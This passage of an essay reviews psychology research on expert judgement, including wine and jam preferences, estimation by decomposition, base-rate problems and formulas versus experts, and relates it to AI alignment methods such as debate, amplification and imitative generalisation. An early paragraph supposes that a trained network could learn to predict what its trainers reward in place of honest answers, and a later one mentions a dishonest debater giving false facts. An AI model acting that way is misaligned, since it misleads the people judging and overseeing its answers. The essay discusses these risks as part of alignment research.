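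For physics, the book might include the advice to try energy before forces. A debater could then cite the book without anyone having to search the training data again. Imitative generalisation also makes the way a lesson extends to new cases depend on what people find plausible, rather than on the quirks of neural networks, as in ordinary training. A network trained in the ordinary way might even learn to predict what its trainers will reward, which can fit the training data better than honest answers do if the data contains mistakes.

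Barnes didn't claim to have a version that would work in practice. A book of everything a large AI system has learned would be far too long for anyone to read. People would need debate or amplification to judge whether it's plausible and to apply it, so the method depends on factored cognition too. The book also has to be about as easy for a computer to improve as a neural network, and still be understandable to people. Barnes called this the core problem and had no solution.

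Like a track record, the method needs examples with known answers, and it relies on people's sense of what is plausible. In the husky example, people can justify their preference by pointing out that a dog doesn't change breed when the snow melts. If the claim in the book were instead that research groups that often change their methods tend to make more discoveries, many people would have an opinion, but it might itself be only an intuition.

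## What psychology has measured about expert judgement

If an expert's intuition can't be broken into steps, asking for the steps may make the expert's judgement worse. Psychologists have found this in some experiments. In other experiments, people judged better after splitting a question into parts. Simple formulas have also often beaten experts who had the same information.

### Giving reasons for a preference

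Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings of the jams. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who didn't.

A second experiment studied how 243 students chose among college courses. One group analysed the reasons for their preferences, and another evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. The second group's result is more troubling for factored cognition, because rating a course attribute by attribute is a decomposition.

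The researchers explain the two results differently. Analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria. Someone who has to say why they like a jam may mention the seeds only because they are easy to mention, and then base their choice on them. Evaluating many attributes makes the options look more alike. A brilliant lecturer may be the best reason to take a course, but counts for little as one item on a long list.

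Agreement with experts is also only one way to judge a preference. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted that a change of attitude after giving reasons isn't harmful in itself, and that the new attitudes could even be better informed. They still expected some bad consequences, because people often form satisfactory preferences when they aren't asked for reasons.

These results are a bigger problem for amplification than for debate. In amplification, a poor list of reasons leads directly to a poor answer, while a debater can find the answer first and then look for the reasons.

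### Describing a wine

People who describe a face from memory can become worse at recognising it. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing, and have also found it with colours, music and maps. *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (Melcher and Schooler, 1996) tested whether the effect depends on expertise. Of its 107 participants, 39 rarely or never drank red wine, 43 drank it regularly but had little or no training, and 25 were wine professionals or had taken several wine seminars.

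Each participant tasted a red wine for up to a minute. About half then spent four minutes describing it, while the others did a crossword. Everyone then tasted four wines and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the original. Each person's score was the rating for the right wine minus the average rating for the other three, so a perfect score was 6.

Describing the wine made only the untrained regular drinkers worse at recognising it, by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. The experts' performance barely changed, and the novices improved slightly but not significantly. Without a description, the regular drinkers recognised wines about as well as the experts, but they averaged only 1.9 out of 4 on a short wine quiz, compared with the experts' 3.8. The regular drinkers could taste differences they had no words for, and describing the wine seems to have made them rely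 on the words they did have.

The experiment was small, with only about 20 regular drinkers in each condition. The effect also disappeared when participants repeated the test with new wines, as it had in earlier studies of faces and music. However, research on faces gives some support to the idea that the effect depends on expertise. Describing a face made people worse at recognising faces of their own race, which they generally recognise better, but not faces of other races.

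*Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts*, a later study, had 24 experts and 24 novices smell wines and other things, and half of the participants named the smells. The experts named smells better and remembered wines better, but had no advantage in remembering other smells. As the title indicates, their skill with words did not explain their better memory. Training may therefore let experts talk about a wine without forgetting its taste, but recognising the wine seems to be a separate skill.

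### Estimating a number in parts

Numerical estimates are easier to study because they have right answers. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate quantities such as how many pairs of men's trousers American manufacturers make each year. Some participants guessed the number directly. Others estimated several parts and multiplied them, as one might multiply the number of men by the number of pairs each buys.

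The table shows the average errors as ratios. An error of 2 means that the estimate was twice or half the right answer.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Right answer | Error of direct guess | Error from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
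| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

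Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. It worsened the estimates for three of the four small quantities, by a factor of almost ten for the Argentine immigrants.

A little arithmetic shows why splitting can have such different effects. When people multiply the parts, they also multiply the errors, so the logarithms of the errors add up. If the logarithm of the error in part *i* has a standard deviation of σᵢ, and the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the product is

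√(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²).

Suppose there are three parts and people are typically wrong about each by a factor of 3. The combined estimate is then typically wrong by a factor of about 7, which is much better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 100 but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of 2. If all three errors go in the same direction, the combined estimate is wrong by a factor of 27.

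Splitting a question therefore helps only if the parts are enough easier than the whole, which factored cognition also requires. The question about Argentine immigrants didn't meet this condition, since participants disagreed about each part as much as about the total. Armstrong had been more optimistic in 1975. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, which he wrote with Denniston and Gordon, reported an experiment on 151 people. The results suggested that splitting improves judgement, especially when people know little about the problem. The 1994 study concluded that the method has more limited value. A later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, associates the method mainly with highly uncertain quantities and warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

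Participants also overestimated their own accuracy. Those who worked from parts expected 32.6% of their answers to be within 10% of the true value, but 9.0% were. Those who guessed directly expected 38.9% to be that close, but 10.9% were.

### Checking someone else's number

In those experiments, the researchers provided the decompositions. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to make their own and use them to evaluate an answer they were given, which is closer to a debate judge's task. People could learn to construct complete and useful decompositions for this purpose, but false information about a fact they used could seriously bias the result. A dishonest debater would have a strong incentive to provide such information, and the judge would depend on the opponent to correct it.

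People may also have all the relevant facts and not know how to combine them. Suppose that 1 in 100 people has a disease, and that a test gives the right result for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. Among 1,000 people, the test is positive for 9 of the 10 who are sick and for 99 of the 990 who are healthy. A person who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 108 chance, or about 8%, of being sick. Many people give a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is.

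Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984), in *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, tested several ways to help college students solve such problems. Students who listed the relevant factors did no better than students without help. A step-by-step procedure improved answers to the first problem but not the second. A tutorial worked best, but after it only 42% of answers to the first problem and 31% to the second were within 0.10 of the correct probability. A judge who accepts every fact in an argument may likewise need some teaching to tell what the facts imply.

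### Rating the parts separately

Most judgements of quality can't be checked against a right answer, so researchers often measure whether people agree with each other. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to have reviewers rate the parts of grant proposals separately, on the grounds that nobody had tested the method on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) therefore measured agreement between raters at scientific conferences in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. Some participants gave each talk a single overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria.

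The separate ratings agreed better in four of the six sessions, and three of these differences were statistically significant. The separate ratings also agreed better for posters, but not significantly. Part of the advantage may come from having more ratings. If each rating contains an independent random error, averaging five ratings reduces the typical error to 1/√5, or about 45%, of that of a single rating. Averaging, like voting on the steps of a claim tree, doesn't remove a mistake that everyone makes, so raters may agree closely and still choose the wrong talks.

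*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) compared participants' ratings of colleges with a different standard, their own choices between pairs of colleges. Ratings built from separate judgements matched those choices better than overall ratings did, but in the second experiment this was true only for a set of 10 colleges and not for a set of 60. Participants preferred giving overall ratings in all three experiments, which also covered job applicants. The researchers suspected that people like overall ratings because they make it easier to let in appealing but illegitimate criteria.

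Research on education is less favourable. In a talk on assessing teaching and students' work, Sadler argued that marking by criteria fixed in advance has weak theoretical support and often leads to unsound judgements. The alternative is to judge the whole first and unpack the judgement afterwards, which resembles a debater stating an answer and then defending it. Sadler's claim is an argument rather than an experimental result. Sievers (2023) notes in a master's thesis, *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment*, that education researchers still don't agree on which method is more reliable.

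### Experts against formulas

The largest body of evidence compares two ways of combining the same information. Either an expert forms an overall judgement from test scores, interviews and records, or a formula gives each item a weight and adds them up. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of 17 studies with 25 samples of workers and students. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with what happened later. A correlation of 0 means the predictions were no help, and 1 means they were perfect.

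| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College and graduate grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation in job performance between people, and the experts' judgements for about 8%. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information than the formulas used. Under the strictest correction for using a formula on a different sample from the one it was fitted to, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not predict any outcome better than the formulas.

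Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with a framework called the lens model, which separates the reasons why an expert's predictions may be inaccurate. If experts have no valid insights beyond the items in the formula, the accuracy of their predictions is

*G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ,

where *R*ₑ is the accuracy of the best formula, *G* is how closely the expert's usual weighting agrees with the best weighting, and *R*ₛ is how consistently the expert applies it. If *R*ₑ is 0.44 and the other two are both 0.8, the expert's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.44 × 0.8, or about 0.28. These values of *G* and *R*ₛ are only illustrative, but they show how two moderate weaknesses can produce the gap for job performance. Earlier research had found that experts' additional insights are usually worth little or nothing.

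Experts can be so inconsistent that a formula imitating their judgement is more accurate than they are. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how each clinician weighted the test scores and turned those weights into a formula. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

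Formulas don't always predict better than experts. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas did better in 63 of the 136 studies in that review, experts did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65.

### When an intuition deserves trust

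Kahneman and Klein began their article expecting to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Klein had studied how firefighters and other professionals use it successfully. They agreed that skilled intuition develops only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and people can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that this kind of expertise depends on such conditions.

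Fire commanders can often sense that a building is about to collapse, because there are probably early signs and they have seen many fires. Traders can't learn to predict the price of a particular stock in this way, since the price would already reflect any reliable public sign. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid, but who was infecting them by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

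A person's confidence doesn't show whether these conditions hold, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a skilled one. Experts can also be skilled at one task but not at a closely related one. Auditors, for example, may be good at assessing unpaid bills but much worse at detecting fraud. Similarly, researchers who get quick feedback on individual experiments but not on research directions could have excellent intuitions about the next experiment but poor ones about the whole programme, and feel equally sure of both.

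### Noticing the cues

In the hiring studies, the formulas replaced experts only in combining the information, some of which still came from people who had interviewed the applicants or watched them in exercises. Kuncel and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. Verbal overshadowing suggests that a wine drinker may notice something that is lost when they try to write it down. So combining cues can often be broken into smaller tasks successfully, but perceiving them may not be.

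This favours combining the answers in a claim tree by an agreed rule, like the majority rule for the 99 papers. A formula needs a list of relevant items, and showing that it works takes many similar cases with known outcomes. Research plans rarely have these, though Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts can set the weights when data is scarce. The answers at the leaves would still depend on someone noticing that a control group looks wrong or that an explanation is too convenient.

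Some of this noticing can be put into words with enough work. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the cues, some of which weren't in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings at another hospital and used them to train new nurses. But the new nurses would see infants every day, whereas a judge in a debate might only read a description of one.

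None of these studies tested whether a judge without the skill can check an expert's verdict when a capable advocate argues for each side. The nearest evidence is mixed. Chess stars such as Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters missed, but those grandmasters, who were experts themselves, could recognise that the star was right when led through the position. Melcher and Schooler cite a study by Lawless in which experts matched white wines to other experts' descriptions better than novices did, so the descriptions were less useful to people without the training.

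The infections would be a good case for testing debate, because a later blood test shows who was right. Two experienced nurses could argue about whether an infant is infected, with one assigned to defend the wrong answer, before a judge who has never worked in a hospital. Researchers could compare the judge's accuracy with that of a judge who hears from only one nurse. They could also see whether the judge does better when the nurses can point to the infant than when they can only describe it.
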